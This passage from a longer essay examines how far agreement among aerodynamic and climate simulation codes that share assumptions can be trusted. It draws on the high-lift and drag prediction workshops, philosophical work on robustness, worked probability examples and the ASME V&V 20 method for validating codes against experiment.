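Subtracting one simulation's result from another's gives a good estimate of a design change's effect only if both have about the same error. The fourth workshop tested this at an angle of attack of 7.05 degrees with three flap settings. The inboard flap was at 37, 40 or 43 degrees, and the outboard flap was always 3 degrees less.

In the wind tunnel, lift rose when the flap angle increased from 37 to 40 degrees and again from 40 to 43. In most of the simulations, lift rose with the first increase but fell with the second. The pitching moment also generally changed in the wrong direction between 40 and 43 degrees. A designer relying on one of these codes would have concluded that the last 3 degrees of flap reduced lift, and most of the other codes would have given the same result.

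The median RANS lift coefficient at the middle setting was close to the measured one, so a check at that setting alone would have missed the problem. The error came from separation on the flap and changed with the flap angle, so it didn't cancel when settings were compared. Three results came closest to the measured trend in lift, two from RANS and one from a lattice-Boltzmann code, which simulates the air as populations of moving particles. Of the three, only the lattice-Boltzmann result also had roughly the right trend in pitching moment, and it showed less of the false separation on the outer flap.

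Subtracting one simulated result from another can still work when flow separation changes less between the two cases. Rumsey reports that codes at the third workshop predicted the effect of adding an engine to the wing fairly well, except near maximum lift.

### What scale-resolving simulations add

Scale-resolving simulations rely less on a turbulence model. Hybrid methods use RANS inside the boundary layer and compute the larger eddies elsewhere. Wall-modelled large-eddy simulation computes the larger eddies in most of the boundary layer too, and uses a formula only for the thin region next to the surface.

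At the fourth workshop, the scale-resolving methods performed best near maximum lift. Their scatter, about 0.15, was similar to that of the adapted RANS results, and their median lift was also close to the measurement. The two groups were therefore equally consistent, and only the oil patterns from the wind tunnel showed that the scale-resolving codes predicted the flow on the outer wing better. Their scatter is a rough estimate because it is based on only three hybrid results at this angle.

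At 7.05 degrees the ranking was different. The RANS median was closer than either the hybrid median, which was too low by roughly 0.05 to 0.07, or the wall-modelled median, which was too high by about 0.04. Rumsey and colleagues estimate that a typical wall-modelled run takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as a RANS run, and a hybrid run 10 to 15 times as much.

Hybrid simulations could also inherit the RANS error. When teams started a hybrid run from a RANS solution at the same angle, the result seemed to keep that solution's massive separation. Starting from undisturbed air, or from a hybrid solution at another angle, worked better.

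### The fifth workshop

The fifth workshop, in August 2024, began with a simpler aircraft, a wing and body with no slats or flaps, at 11 degrees. Its RANS group selected results that had settled properly and changed little on finer meshes. The selected lift coefficients all lay between 1.075 and 1.080 for the SA model, and between 1.067 and 1.071 for its corrected version. Each set agreed to within half a per cent, but the two sets didn't overlap, and they showed different flow near the back edge of the wing. Their pitching moments differed by roughly a tenth.

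The two models can't both be exactly right, and there was no measurement to decide between them.

The scale-resolving codes agreed less well on this aircraft. The High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024) puts the spread of their plausible lift coefficients at about 0.03 for hybrid methods and 0.1 for wall-modelled ones. It describes the wall-modelled results as converging on two different answers. The committee would expect measurements from different wind tunnels to agree within about 0.01.

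The order reversed near maximum lift with slats and flaps out. On three versions of the aircraft, the scatter was between 0.47 and 0.67 for RANS and between 0.06 and 0.19 for the scale-resolving methods. On the full landing configuration past the stall, every RANS solution showed false separation behind the slat brackets, while every scale-resolving solution had a more realistic pattern. This analysis was preliminary, but it fits the results of the previous workshops.

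The High Lift Prediction Workshop's committee and its RANS group didn't fully agree about the cause. The committee saw convincing evidence that RANS turbulence models can't reliably predict separated flow. The RANS group concluded that nobody could yet judge the models' accuracy at high angles on the versions with slats, because the calculations often failed to settle and the results kept changing on finer meshes.

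As a counterexample, one team's SA results for the wing with slats but no flaps settled fully at every angle and had none of the false wedges. *RANS Prediction of Aerodynamic Characteristics of CRM-HL Configuration Using OpenFOAM*, by Sereez, Lambert and Goman, describes that team's work, which used an open-source code and specially made meshes. In another participant's test at 10 degrees, removing the slat brackets, or even just their mounts, let a calculation settle completely.

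Part of the shared error may therefore come from how codes and meshes handle the brackets, and the rest from the turbulence model. However, the counterexample comes from only one team's work on a simpler aircraft. The 2022 results from adapted meshes also count against a purely numerical explanation, because improving the mesh made the codes agree more closely but did not remove the false separation.

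Wall-modelled codes also shared errors. Kiris (2024), in *WMLES Technology Focus Group Summary*, reports that only three of nine submissions for the full landing configuration came within 2% of the measured maximum lift. Those three predicted too much lift on the inboard flap and too little on the outboard one, so the errors offset each other in the total, though Kiris judges such cancellation to be much weaker than in RANS. For the version with flaps but no engine, every participant predicted a maximum lift more than 2% too low. The teams submitted most of the results for these versions without having seen the measurements.

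So many codes erring in the same direction suggests a shared cause. Kiris notes that none of the meshes had enough points on the flaps. Ten of the codes also made no special provision for the change from smooth to turbulent flow. One team treated part of the slats as having smooth flow, keeping the same mesh and numerical method, and its maximum lift moved towards the measurement. But its solution then had too much lift on the outer wing and too little near the body. A second team tried a similar treatment and found the result very sensitive to one adjustable threshold, and choosing that threshold to match the lift measured in the tunnel would be calibration.

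One submission solved equations with no viscosity, so it had neither a boundary layer nor a turbulence model in the usual sense. Its maximum lift on the full landing configuration was reasonable, but its flow over the wing was wrong. Kiris attributes the reasonable lift to a lot of errors cancelling out.

After the fifth workshop, NASA held a workshop on high-fidelity simulation in 2025. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises its closing discussion. The sixth High-Lift Prediction Workshop was still being planned in January 2026, when *RANS Technical Focus Group (TFG)* (Diskin and Park, 2026) presented its test cases and proposed questions for the RANS teams. The fifth workshop's RANS group had suggested simplifying the slat brackets in future tests, which would help separate the errors the brackets cause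 from those of the turbulence model.

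## How much agreement is worth when methods share assumptions

Agreement between codes supports an answer only to the extent that the codes would probably have disagreed if it were wrong. Most groups of codes share some possible sources of error but not others, so their agreement is usually some evidence but rarely conclusive. With a few assumptions, we can estimate how strong that evidence is.

### Independent errors

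Two methods have independent errors if learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. When the results are numbers, such as lift coefficients, independence also requires that knowing the size and direction of one error doesn't help predict the other.

Methods with different authors, software or institutions can still share the assumptions that cause errors. At the high-lift workshops, separately written codes with the same turbulence model showed the same false separation, and interpretability methods from different laboratories can likewise share a premise. But a single experimenter can measure a wing's lift both with a balance and by summing surface pressure readings. The errors in these two measurements are largely independent, although any fault in the wind tunnel affects both.

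How independent two codes' errors are also depends on what the codes are used to predict. Two codes with the same turbulence model may have nearly independent errors at a low angle of attack, where the model works well and most of the error is numerical. Near stall, both codes may be wrong in the same way because they share the model's error.

### The effective number of methods

Engineers with results from *n* codes often average them, hoping that the errors will cancel. How well this works depends on the correlation between the errors, *ρ*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together in exact proportion. Let each code's error have variance *σ*² (its average squared distance from its own mean), and let every pair of codes have the same correlation. The variance of the average error is then

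$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

In the left-hand bracket, the first term comes from the codes' own variances and the second from the *n*(*n* − 1) ways of pairing one code with another. If *m* codes had independent errors, the variance of their average would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of codes:

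$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Actual number of codes | Effective number, *ρ* = 0.1 | Effective number, *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred codes are worth about as much as two independent ones.

Averaging the results of several codes does not reduce a bias they share. If each code's error is *b* + *e*, where *b* is the same for every code and *e* is specific to one, then the average error is *b* plus the average of the *e*'s, and only the second part shrinks as the number of codes grows. For example, suppose the true lift coefficient is 2.52 and a shared turbulence model lowers every result by 0.10. Three codes with specific errors of +0.03, −0.02 and −0.01 give 2.45, 2.40 and 2.41. The specific errors cancel, but the average is 2.42, which is still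 0.10 too low and further from the true value than the first code's result.

The effective number may not reflect such a bias. Correlation measures how errors vary around their means, for instance from one wing to the next. If every code is 0.10 too low on every wing, the bias is constant and doesn't affect the correlation. *ρ* could then be zero and the effective number could equal the actual number, even though the average was still 0.10 too low.

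### Three codes that can fail together

Suppose engineers use several codes to predict whether a wing will stall below 18 degrees. There is a 20% chance that an assumption the codes share fails for this wing, in which case they all give the same wrong answer. Otherwise, each code is right 95% of the time, independently of the others.

If the claim is true, a single code returns yes with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If it is false, the code returns yes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. A yes is therefore about 3.2 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

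For three codes that all answer yes, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.95^3}{0.2+0.8\times0.05^3} = \frac{0.6859}{0.2001}\approx 3.4$$

The second and third codes have added almost no evidence. Three codes that were each right 76% of the time, but with independent errors, would give a likelihood ratio of (0.76/0.24)³, or about 32 to 1. Someone who started out 50% sure of the claim would end up 97% sure with the independent codes, but only 77% sure with the codes that share an assumption.

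If one of these codes is wrong, the probability that a second is also wrong rises from 24% to 84%, so their errors are strongly correlated.

Adding more codes can't help much more. In the ratio for *n* unanimous codes, the numerator is at most 0.8 and the denominator is at least 0.2, so the ratio can't exceed 4. At 4 to 1, the person who started undecided would be 80% sure, the same as the probability that the shared assumption holds.

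| Codes answering yes | With the shared assumption | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.6 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 to 1 | about 100,000 to 1 |

If a failure of the shared assumption misleads every code without exception, ten unanimous codes are weaker evidence than one. Codes that are each wrong 5% of the time when the assumption holds should occasionally disagree, so perfect unanimity among ten of them is partly a sign that the assumption has failed. If each code instead gives the wrong answer 95% of the time when the assumption fails, the ratio rises from 3.3 for one code to just under 4 for three, and stays below 4 however many more agree.

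Two other steps would help more than adding similar codes. If experiments on similar wings cut the probability that the assumption fails from 0.2 to 0.05, a yes from a single code would be worth about 9 to 1. The engineers could also use two codes that are each right 76% of the time but rely on different assumptions that fail independently. If both returned yes, the ratio would be about 10 to 1.

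### The case for agreement

Population biologists had a similar problem in the 1960s. Their models left out most of nature, so they couldn't always tell whether a result came from the biology in the model or from one of its simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed studying each problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify it differently. He writes that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and he calls a result a robust theorem if the different models lead to similar results.

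His example of a robust theorem is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. One of his models has a few distinct habitats and another has a continuous range of them. Both ignore genetics, so he checked the theorem with a third model that includes a simple genetic system. All three supported it.

Levins also describes a theorem that failed, although two models agreed on it. It holds that species with a high natural growth rate have smaller populations on average. One source for it is the standard equation for population growth,

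$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r\,x\,(K-x)}{K}$$

where *x* is the size of the population, *r* is its natural growth rate and *K* is the number that the environment can support. Another biologist, Leigh, had found the same result in a model of many predators and prey that has no *K*. Levins traced both results to a common quirk. In these models, a high growth rate also makes an overlarge population crash faster, which nobody had meant the growth rate to do. He adds that outside predators can reverse the result. If they remove a fixed share *p* of the population, it settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which is larger when *r* is larger.

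The philosopher William Wimsatt later gave a probabilistic argument for robustness, which *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) sets out. If each of *n* methods has a probability *p* of being misleading, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them are misleading at once is *pⁿ*, which shrinks with every method added. Three independent methods that each fail 24% of the time would all fail together 1.4% of the time. The three codes with the shared assumption also fail 24% of the time each, but they all fail together 20% of the time.

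### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach accepts Wimsatt's arithmetic but doubts that scientists look for independence when they vary their methods. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water. Brown first thought the motion might be peculiar to that plant's large, cylindrical grains, so he tried pollen from other plants. Then he tried powdered minerals, in case the motion came from something alive. All of them moved. Decades later, the physicist Jean Perrin cited such experiments as evidence that the motion came from the liquid.

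Brown's experiments used the same water, microscope and lighting, so if one was misleading, the others probably were too. They were still persuasive because each changed the one thing that a particular rival explanation depended on. According to Schupbach, a new method adds support if the favoured explanation predicts that it will give the same result and a rival that hasn't been ruled out predicts that it won't.

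Suppose a code predicts that a wing will stall early, and an engineer considers three explanations. She gives a probability of 0.5 to the real wing stalling early, 0.3 to the mesh being too coarse and 0.2 to the turbulence model being wrong. A second code with the same turbulence model and a much finer mesh then predicts the same stall, which would be very unlikely if the coarse mesh were to blame. Removing the mesh explanation and rescaling the other two raises the probability of a real early stall to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. But the probability that the turbulence model is wrong also rises, from 0.2 to about 0.29, because the second code did nothing to test it. A third code of the same kind would leave both probabilities unchanged.

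This makes Schupbach's account more useful than counting codes, because it helps researchers identify what the next method should change. It also explains how methods can agree for years and still be wrong. Early electron microscope images showed bag-like structures, called mesosomes, inside bacteria. When biologists prepared their samples differently, the mesosomes no longer appeared, and they turned out to be artefacts.

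The account is limited because nobody can design a method to rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of. Rival explanations that are compatible with the favoured one also need more care. Greenhouse gases and the sun could both contribute to a warming trend, so evidence against the sun's role also removes some of the ways greenhouse gases could have contributed. Schupbach argues that a new result usually still adds support in such cases, but only under further conditions. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, is stricter and considers agreement a reliable sign of support only when the competing hypotheses are mutually exclusive.

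### The case against

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, attack the logic of robustness. If at least one model in a group is true and every model in the group implies a result, the result must be true. But if all the models are false, as Levins's "lies" are by his own description, the result they share may be false too. If nobody knows whether any of the models is true, their agreement proves nothing. Orzack and Sober also object that Levins's models can't be independent, because he requires them to share a biological assumption.

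Levins's defenders can answer that he was arguing for a narrower claim. If the shared assumption *C* implies the result *R* when combined with each of the simplifications *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, and those simplifications cover every plausible alternative, then *C* leads to *R* whichever simplification is closest to nature. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, argues that a properly stated robust theorem is confirmed to some degree even without direct empirical evidence.

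The agreement supports the link from *C* to *R*, but the evidence for *C* has to come from somewhere else. For airflow codes, *C* might be a turbulence model, and the simplifications might be different meshes and numerical methods. Agreement between the codes would then count towards verification, not validation. In a more recent defence of robustness, Lehtinen likewise argues that it strengthens indirect links between evidence and a theorem without making the theorem highly probable overall.

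This dispute has practical consequences in climate science. Schupbach cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 relying on agreement between models to inspire confidence in their results. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked whether such agreement shows that a hypothesis about future climate is likely to be true, that scientists should be significantly more confident in it, or that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure. She concludes that none of these follows for the models of the time, at least by the arguments she considers. Other evidence may still support the hypothesis.

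Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, is more favourable, but she relies on more than agreement. She considers models that share a cause, such as greenhouse gases, and differ in other parts that have independent support. She argues that if such models repeatedly reproduce 20th-century warming, their success may indicate how much confidence the shared cause deserves. *Robustness of Climate Models* (2022), a conference abstract, suggests that Parker and Lloyd describe different kinds of robustness. That seems right, because Lloyd's models have already matched observations, while Parker asks what agreement adds when models predict a climate that nobody has observed yet.

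### Counting climate models

The projections in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report came mostly from simple averages over more than twenty models. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) estimated how many independent models this collection, known as CMIP3, effectively contained.

They compared 24 of the models with observations from 1979 to 1999 for 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind. At each grid point, they subtracted the observed value from the simulated one and divided the difference by the observed standard deviation, which put all the quantities on a common scale. This gave them a map of each model's errors for each quantity and season.

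The models' error maps looked alike. For rainfall, their correlations with the average error map ranged from 0.52 for the least typical model to 0.81 for the most typical. The average correlation between two models' error maps was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity.

Pennell and Reichler then removed the shared pattern from each map, to see whether the models were still alike in other ways. One of their two methods uses the eigenvalues *λ* of the table of correlations between models, which measure how much of the variation each separate pattern accounts for:

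$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2}$$

The result is 24 if the models' errors are all uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. For the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, it came to about 7.5. The other method, based on the spread of correlations between grid points, gave about 9. Estimates for single quantities ranged from about 3 to 15.

When Pennell and Reichler left the shared pattern in, the eigenvalue method gave only 3 to 4. That figure is more relevant to the value of agreement, because an error that all the models share is the most likely to mislead people who compare them. But some of the shared pattern may come from errors in the observations, which affect every model's map.

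These figures aren't directly comparable with the effective number for averages, because the eigenvalue formula squares the correlations. If every pair of models has the same correlation *ρ*, the formula becomes *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*²). At a correlation of 0.5, 24 models count as 3.6 by this formula but only 1.9 by the formula for averages.

Choosing one model per institution would not have made the errors independent. After Pennell and Reichler removed the shared pattern, nine pairs of models were still significantly correlated, and the models in every pair came from the same centre or shared code. Dropping six of these models raised the effective number of models by less than 10%, so most of the overlap must have had other causes. Another typical model would have added only 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

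Pennell and Reichler acknowledge that they measured the models' errors in simulating the average present-day climate, and that a model's skill at this may be a poor guide to its skill at predicting trends. They needed observations to calculate those errors, so nobody can yet calculate the correlation between the models' errors for the climate of 2100.

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, looked for family relationships among models by grouping those with similar simulated temperature or rainfall. Models were strongly similar if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. This method needs no observations, but it measures similarity in results rather than in errors, so two very accurate models would also resemble each other.

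The next generation of models, CMIP5, matched observations better and no longer included the poorest models, but its models were still not independent. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that most of the new models remained close to their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with other models.

The problem grew in the next generation of models, CMIP6, according to *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma et al., 2022), a manuscript that traces the ancestry of the models' code. One reason is that more of the runs came from the same models. Several CMIP6 models also predict much more warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide than assessments that combine several kinds of evidence, so some CMIP6 averages differ from those assessments.

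## What makes a comparison with experiment a validation

Measurements can reveal an error that a whole group of codes shares, as they did at the high-lift workshops, but not every comparison is good enough to do this. In *CFD Verification and Validation for Industrial Applications*, Mani and Cary describe how Boeing distinguishes validation from benchmarking. In benchmarking, engineers may skip the mesh study or use data collected for purposes other than testing codes. Most of Boeing's code evaluations count as benchmarking because few experiments provide the measurements and error estimates that validation needs.

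### What experimenters have to measure

A code needs inputs, such as the speed and turbulence of the incoming air. Smith points out in *CFD Validation Experiments* that journal articles usually leave out the values of important inputs. An engineer who simulates a published experiment has to guess them, and can't tell whether a mismatch comes from the turbulence model or from the guess. Different turbulence models also need different inputs, so Smith wants modellers to help design the experiment.

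Experimenters traditionally try to control the conditions so that others can repeat their work. For validation, Smith considers recording the conditions more important than controlling them. Nobody can control the wind around a city, but researchers can still use it to test a code if they measure the city's geometry and the incoming air at the time.

The measured result should also be independent of the model being tested. This is difficult because few experimental results are raw instrument readings. The walls of a wind tunnel, for example, change the flow around an aircraft model, so the staff correct the measurements. *Further Investigation of the Support System Effects and Wing Twist* (Rivers, Hunter and Campbell) reports that two NASA tunnels calculate these corrections with a simplified theory of frictionless flow. Using this theory is acceptable when testing a turbulence model, because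 the theory doesn't contain one. If the staff had calculated the corrections with the code under test, the comparison would have been partly circular.

### The ASME calculation

Roache complains that people often take the plain difference between a simulation and an experiment as the model's accuracy. He argues that a validation has to include the uncertainty of both results, and he recommends the method in V&V 20, the ASME standard that Coleman's committee wrote. It uses a comparison error *E* and a validation uncertainty *u*ᵥₐₗ:

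$$E = S - D, \qquad u_{val} = \sqrt{u_{num}^2 + u_{input}^2 + u_D^2}$$

*S* is the simulation's result and *D* is the measured value. The three uncertainties under the root are estimates of the standard deviations of the numerical, input and measurement errors. Their squares add because the variances of unrelated errors add. *E* contains these three errors as well as the model error, so the model error probably lies between *E* − *u*ᵥₐₗ and *E* + *u*ᵥₐₗ.

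As an invented example, suppose a code gives a lift coefficient of 2.40 for an airliner's wing and the tunnel gives 2.52. The engineers might estimate the uncertainties as follows:

- Mesh refinement suggests that a numerical error of about 0.048 remains. The usual method, the grid convergence index, multiplies this by a safety factor so that the result covers the true error about 95% of the time. A factor of 1.25 gives 0.06, which corresponds to a standard uncertainty of roughly 0.03.
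- The wing's angle to the air is uncertain by 0.2 degrees. If lift rises by 0.1 per degree, the input uncertainty is 0.02.
- The instruments and wall corrections add a measurement uncertainty of 0.02.

The calculation is then

$$E = 2.40 - 2.52 = -0.12, \qquad u_{val} = \sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.02^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.041$$

The difference is almost three times the validation uncertainty, so the other errors are unlikely to explain it. The model error is probably between −0.16 and −0.08. Doubling the uncertainty, for about 95% coverage, gives a range from −0.20 to −0.04, which is still entirely below zero, so the model almost certainly predicts too little lift.

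Suppose the engineers had used a much coarser mesh, with a numerical uncertainty of 0.12, and had still got 2.40. The validation uncertainty would be 0.123, and the difference of −0.12 would fall just inside it. The model would be no better, but the comparison could no longer detect its error. A match within the uncertainty is strong evidence only if the uncertainty is small, so readers need *u*ᵥₐₗ as well as *E* to judge the result.

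The calculation doesn't determine whether an error of −0.12, about 5% of the lift, is acceptable. Roache recommends leaving that decision to a later step, because 5% may be good enough for one project and not for another. Some engineers want the tolerance fixed in advance as part of the validation. This would stop anyone from relaxing it after seeing the result, but Roache objects that it ties the validation to a single project.

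### A range of conditions, not a code

According to the NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment*, nobody can validate an entire CFD code. Engineers can validate it only for a range of applications for which they have experimental data, and any use outside that range is a prediction. A code might be off by 0.01 in lift coefficient at an angle of attack of 5 degrees and by 0.30 at 18 degrees, where the flow separates. Calling that code "validated" because of its result at 5 degrees would mislead anyone who needed to use it at 18.

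For complex systems, engineers validate a code against a hierarchy of experiments. The NPARC hierarchy begins with unit problems, such as a turbulent boundary layer on a flat plate, and continues through benchmark cases and subsystems to complete systems, such as a real engine inlet in a wind tunnel. The simplest experiments provide the most detailed and accurate data but are furthest from the intended use. A test of the complete system includes all the relevant physics, but its inputs may be very uncertain and its measurements sparse. Engineers need evidence from several levels, because a code could pass every simple test and still fail on the whole aircraft, where the flows interact.

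Roache doesn't think a validation needs a specific intended use. His example is an experiment on flow over a step that David Driver and Lee Seegmiller published in 1985 and modellers were still using to test codes in 2008. He is right that a comparison can be sound before anyone knows what it will be used for. But anyone who later relies on it for a particular aircraft still has to show that the aircraft's flow is similar enough to the flow in the experiment.

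### Why one matched quantity is weak evidence

Mani and Cary simulated the same step flow with the SA turbulence model. Air separates at the edge of the step and reattaches to the floor downstream. The experimenters measured the reattachment point at 6.26 ± 0.10 step heights from the step. Mani and Cary refined their mesh to 82 million cells because small extra vortices kept appearing and moving the reattachment point. On that mesh, the numerical uncertainty was about 0.01 step heights, but uncertainty in the model's constants added a range about 0.6 step heights wide.

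The measured range of the reattachment point fell inside the simulated range, so it gave no evidence against the model. The simulated pressure in the separated region still differed from the measured pressure. If the experimenters had reported only the reattachment point, the model would have looked more accurate than it was.

Where researchers measure also matters. In another test, Mani and Cary simulated supersonic flow through a long square duct. All the standard turbulence models predicted the air speed reasonably well along a line from the middle of a wall, but none did so along a line from a corner, where the real flow swirls. A nonlinear turbulence model did much better there.

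Smith notes that totals such as lift and drag are generally easier to predict than the pressures and speeds around an object. Many pressure patterns add up to the same lift, so some workshop codes matched the measured lift while predicting the wrong flow pattern. He therefore wants experimenters to measure many kinds of quantities, so that a comparison can show whether a model is right for the right reasons.

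### Fresh data and blind predictions

Engineers can't validate a model on the data they used to calibrate it, and picking whichever mesh, turbulence model or stopping point gives the best match is also calibration. Suppose an engineer tries five defensible setups, and each has an independent 20% chance of matching the measurement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the engineer reports only the best one, an outsider will think the chance of a lucky match was 20%.

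In a blind prediction, engineers submit their results before they see the measurements, so they can't choose a setup because it matches them. Blind predictions also leave a record of failures that might otherwise go unreported. The AIAA's Drag Prediction Workshops, which test codes on airliners at cruising speed, used blind calculations in 2006 and 2009. But a blind test can't correct a false assumption that every participant shares, or an error in the inputs the organisers hand out.

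### Hypersonic tests with the wrong inflow

Experiments also go wrong, which is a serious objection to treating their results as final. If several good codes agree with each other but not with the wind tunnel data, their agreement may be evidence of an error in the data. Something like this happened after a blind comparison at an AIAA meeting in 2001.

The experimenters tested a double cone, whose sides slope at 25 degrees and then steepen to 55, in nitrogen moving at more than nine times the speed of sound. They chose conditions that would keep the flow smooth, so the codes didn't need a turbulence model. Candler, Nompelis and colleagues (2002), in *CFD Validation for Hypersonic Flight*, report that codes based on the Navier-Stokes equations generally matched the experiments very well. But almost all the calculations gave about 20% too much heating on the front of the cone. Most of the Monte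 Carlo calculations, which follow samples of molecules and use a different physical model, also gave too much heating there.

All the participants had used the organisers' figures for the incoming nitrogen, some of which came from a simulation rather than direct measurement. The experimenters had measured the pressure on a probe facing the stream, run a simple one-dimensional code until it reproduced that pressure, and taken the speed, density and temperature from the code.

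That simulation assumed that the vibration of the nitrogen molecules died down as the gas expanded and cooled in the nozzle. The expansion is so fast that the vibration instead stays almost as strong as it was at the nozzle's narrowest point, and its energy isn't available to speed up the gas:

$$h_0 = c_pT + \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 + e_v$$

Here *h*₀ is the total energy per unit mass, *c*ₚ*T* is the part that depends on the gas temperature *T*, *u* is the speed and *e*ᵥ is the trapped vibrational energy. The probe pressure is proportional to *ρu*², where *ρ* is the density, and the heating is roughly proportional to *ρu*³, which is that pressure times the speed. If the true speed is lower than the organisers thought, the same probe pressure implies a higher density and less heating.

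For one run, Candler and colleagues calculated that trapping the vibrational energy would cut the speed from 2,716 to 2,571 m/s and raise the density from 0.548 to 0.612 g/m³. The probe pressure would hardly change, but *ρu*³ would fall by about 5%. A detailed simulation of the nozzle reduced the predicted heating further, but the prediction was still about 10% too high. They reduced the prediction again by assuming that molecules give up only part of their vibrational energy when they hit the surface. Nobody knew that fraction well, so they used 0.5 after finding that values above 0.3 made little difference.

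With this many adjustments, the match could have come from calibration. The first nozzle simulations didn't reproduce the probe pressure, so the researchers switched off the nozzle's turbulence model beyond a point that they chose to fit the pressure measurements. But they hadn't fitted the heating, so it could still test their explanation.

Michael Holden, who had led the experiments, then ran new ones over a fifteenfold range of densities and surveyed the probe pressure during each run. Candler and colleagues predicted the heating and didn't revise the gas conditions after seeing the results. In seven of the eight cone runs they simulated, simulations using the new assumptions matched the measured heating better than those using the old ones.

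For a second shape, a hollow cylinder with a flared end, the new assumptions improved the match with Holden's new tests but generally worsened the match with the old ones, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They concluded that nobody could yet call CFD "validated" for hypersonic flows.

Nompelis, Candler and Holden were more confident about the double cone in *Effect of vibrational nonequilibrium on hypersonic double-cone experiments* (2003). They found that including both the trapped vibration and the incomplete energy transfer brought the predicted heating into agreement with the experiments. But according to *Near-continuum hypersonic oxygen flow over a double cone* (2023), the agreement between calculations and experiments worsened as the energy of the incoming gas increased. Measuring the vibration directly would be a stronger test than inferring it from a nozzle simulation. Jans,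 Lynch and colleagues have made such measurements with lasers in a different shock tunnel, at Sandia.

The ASME calculation would not have revealed the problem by itself. An error in the incoming gas counts as an input error, and the experimenters estimated the uncertainty in the gas before it entered the nozzle at about 5%. An engineer who used 5% as the whole input uncertainty would probably have blamed the codes' physics for most of the 20%. In Smith's experience, the largest uncertainty in an experiment is one the experimenter doesn't know about.

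### A wing that twisted too far

NASA tested the cruise version of its Common Research Model in two wind tunnels to provide data for the Drag Prediction Workshops. Rivers and colleagues compared the measurements with the calculations from the fourth workshop. Lift and drag agreed about as well as expected, but the pitching moment was unusually far off. They first suspected the support that held the model in the tunnel, which the simulations had left out. Adding it to the simulations brought the results closer, but a large difference remained.

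They then checked the shape of the wing. A wing bends and twists under load, so designers decide what shape it should have in flight and work backwards to the shape that the workshop should build. For this model, somebody had skipped the second step, so the workshop built the wing in its flight shape and the air in the tunnel twisted it further. The codes had simulated the intended shape, which was different from the shape of the wing in the tunnels.

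Cameras had recorded the wing's deformation in one of the tunnels. Rivers and colleagues used these measurements to change the wing's twist in the simulations by at most about one degree, then reran them. The simulated pitching moment moved closer to the experiment. Including the support still changed the pitching moment coefficient from −0.010 to 0.034 at an angle of attack of 2 degrees.

The fifth workshop, in June 2012, also used the original shape. Morrison's *Statistical Analysis of CFD Solutions from the Fifth AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop* treats the workshop as an N-version test, in which separately produced programs perform the same task. Teams from four continents used several turbulence models but a common set of meshes, so comparing their results with one another could not have revealed that the shape was wrong.

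In *Aircraft simulations using the new CFD Software from ONERA, DLR, and Airbus*, Stefanin Volpiani, Chapelier and colleagues note that agreement with experiment improved after the organisers corrected the wing's shape for the sixth workshop. *Summary Data from the Sixth AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop* (2018) describes the new shape, which included the twist and bending of the wing under load. NASA now labels the data on its website "original" or "twisted" to show which shape they belong to.

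The two wind tunnels had agreed closely with each other, but both had tested the same metal model. Their agreement was good evidence that the forces measured on that model were right, but it had no bearing on whether the model's shape matched the simulated one. Even after the correction, the codes differed from one another by much more than the tunnels did, so the twist wasn't the only source of error.

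The objection is partly right in both this case and the double-cone case. Without the simulations, the researchers might never have looked for a mistake in the experiments, and a mismatch that appears in many different codes is unlikely to come from one team's programming error. But in the high-lift workshops, many codes also departed from the experiment in the same direction, and there the oil on the wing showed that the codes were wrong. So agreement among codes isn't enough to determine whether the codes or the experiment is wrong. For the twisted wing, researchers settled the question by inspecting the model and measuring its deformation. For the double cone, new heating measurements supported the explanation but did not resolve every mismatch.

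### Simulation in airliner certification

Manufacturers can't test an airliner under every load it might meet, so they rely heavily on calculation. The current US regulation, 14 CFR 25.307 (*Proof of structure*, in CustomsMobile's 2026 copy), allows a manufacturer to use structural analysis only if the structure is of a kind for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise the manufacturer has to run strength tests.

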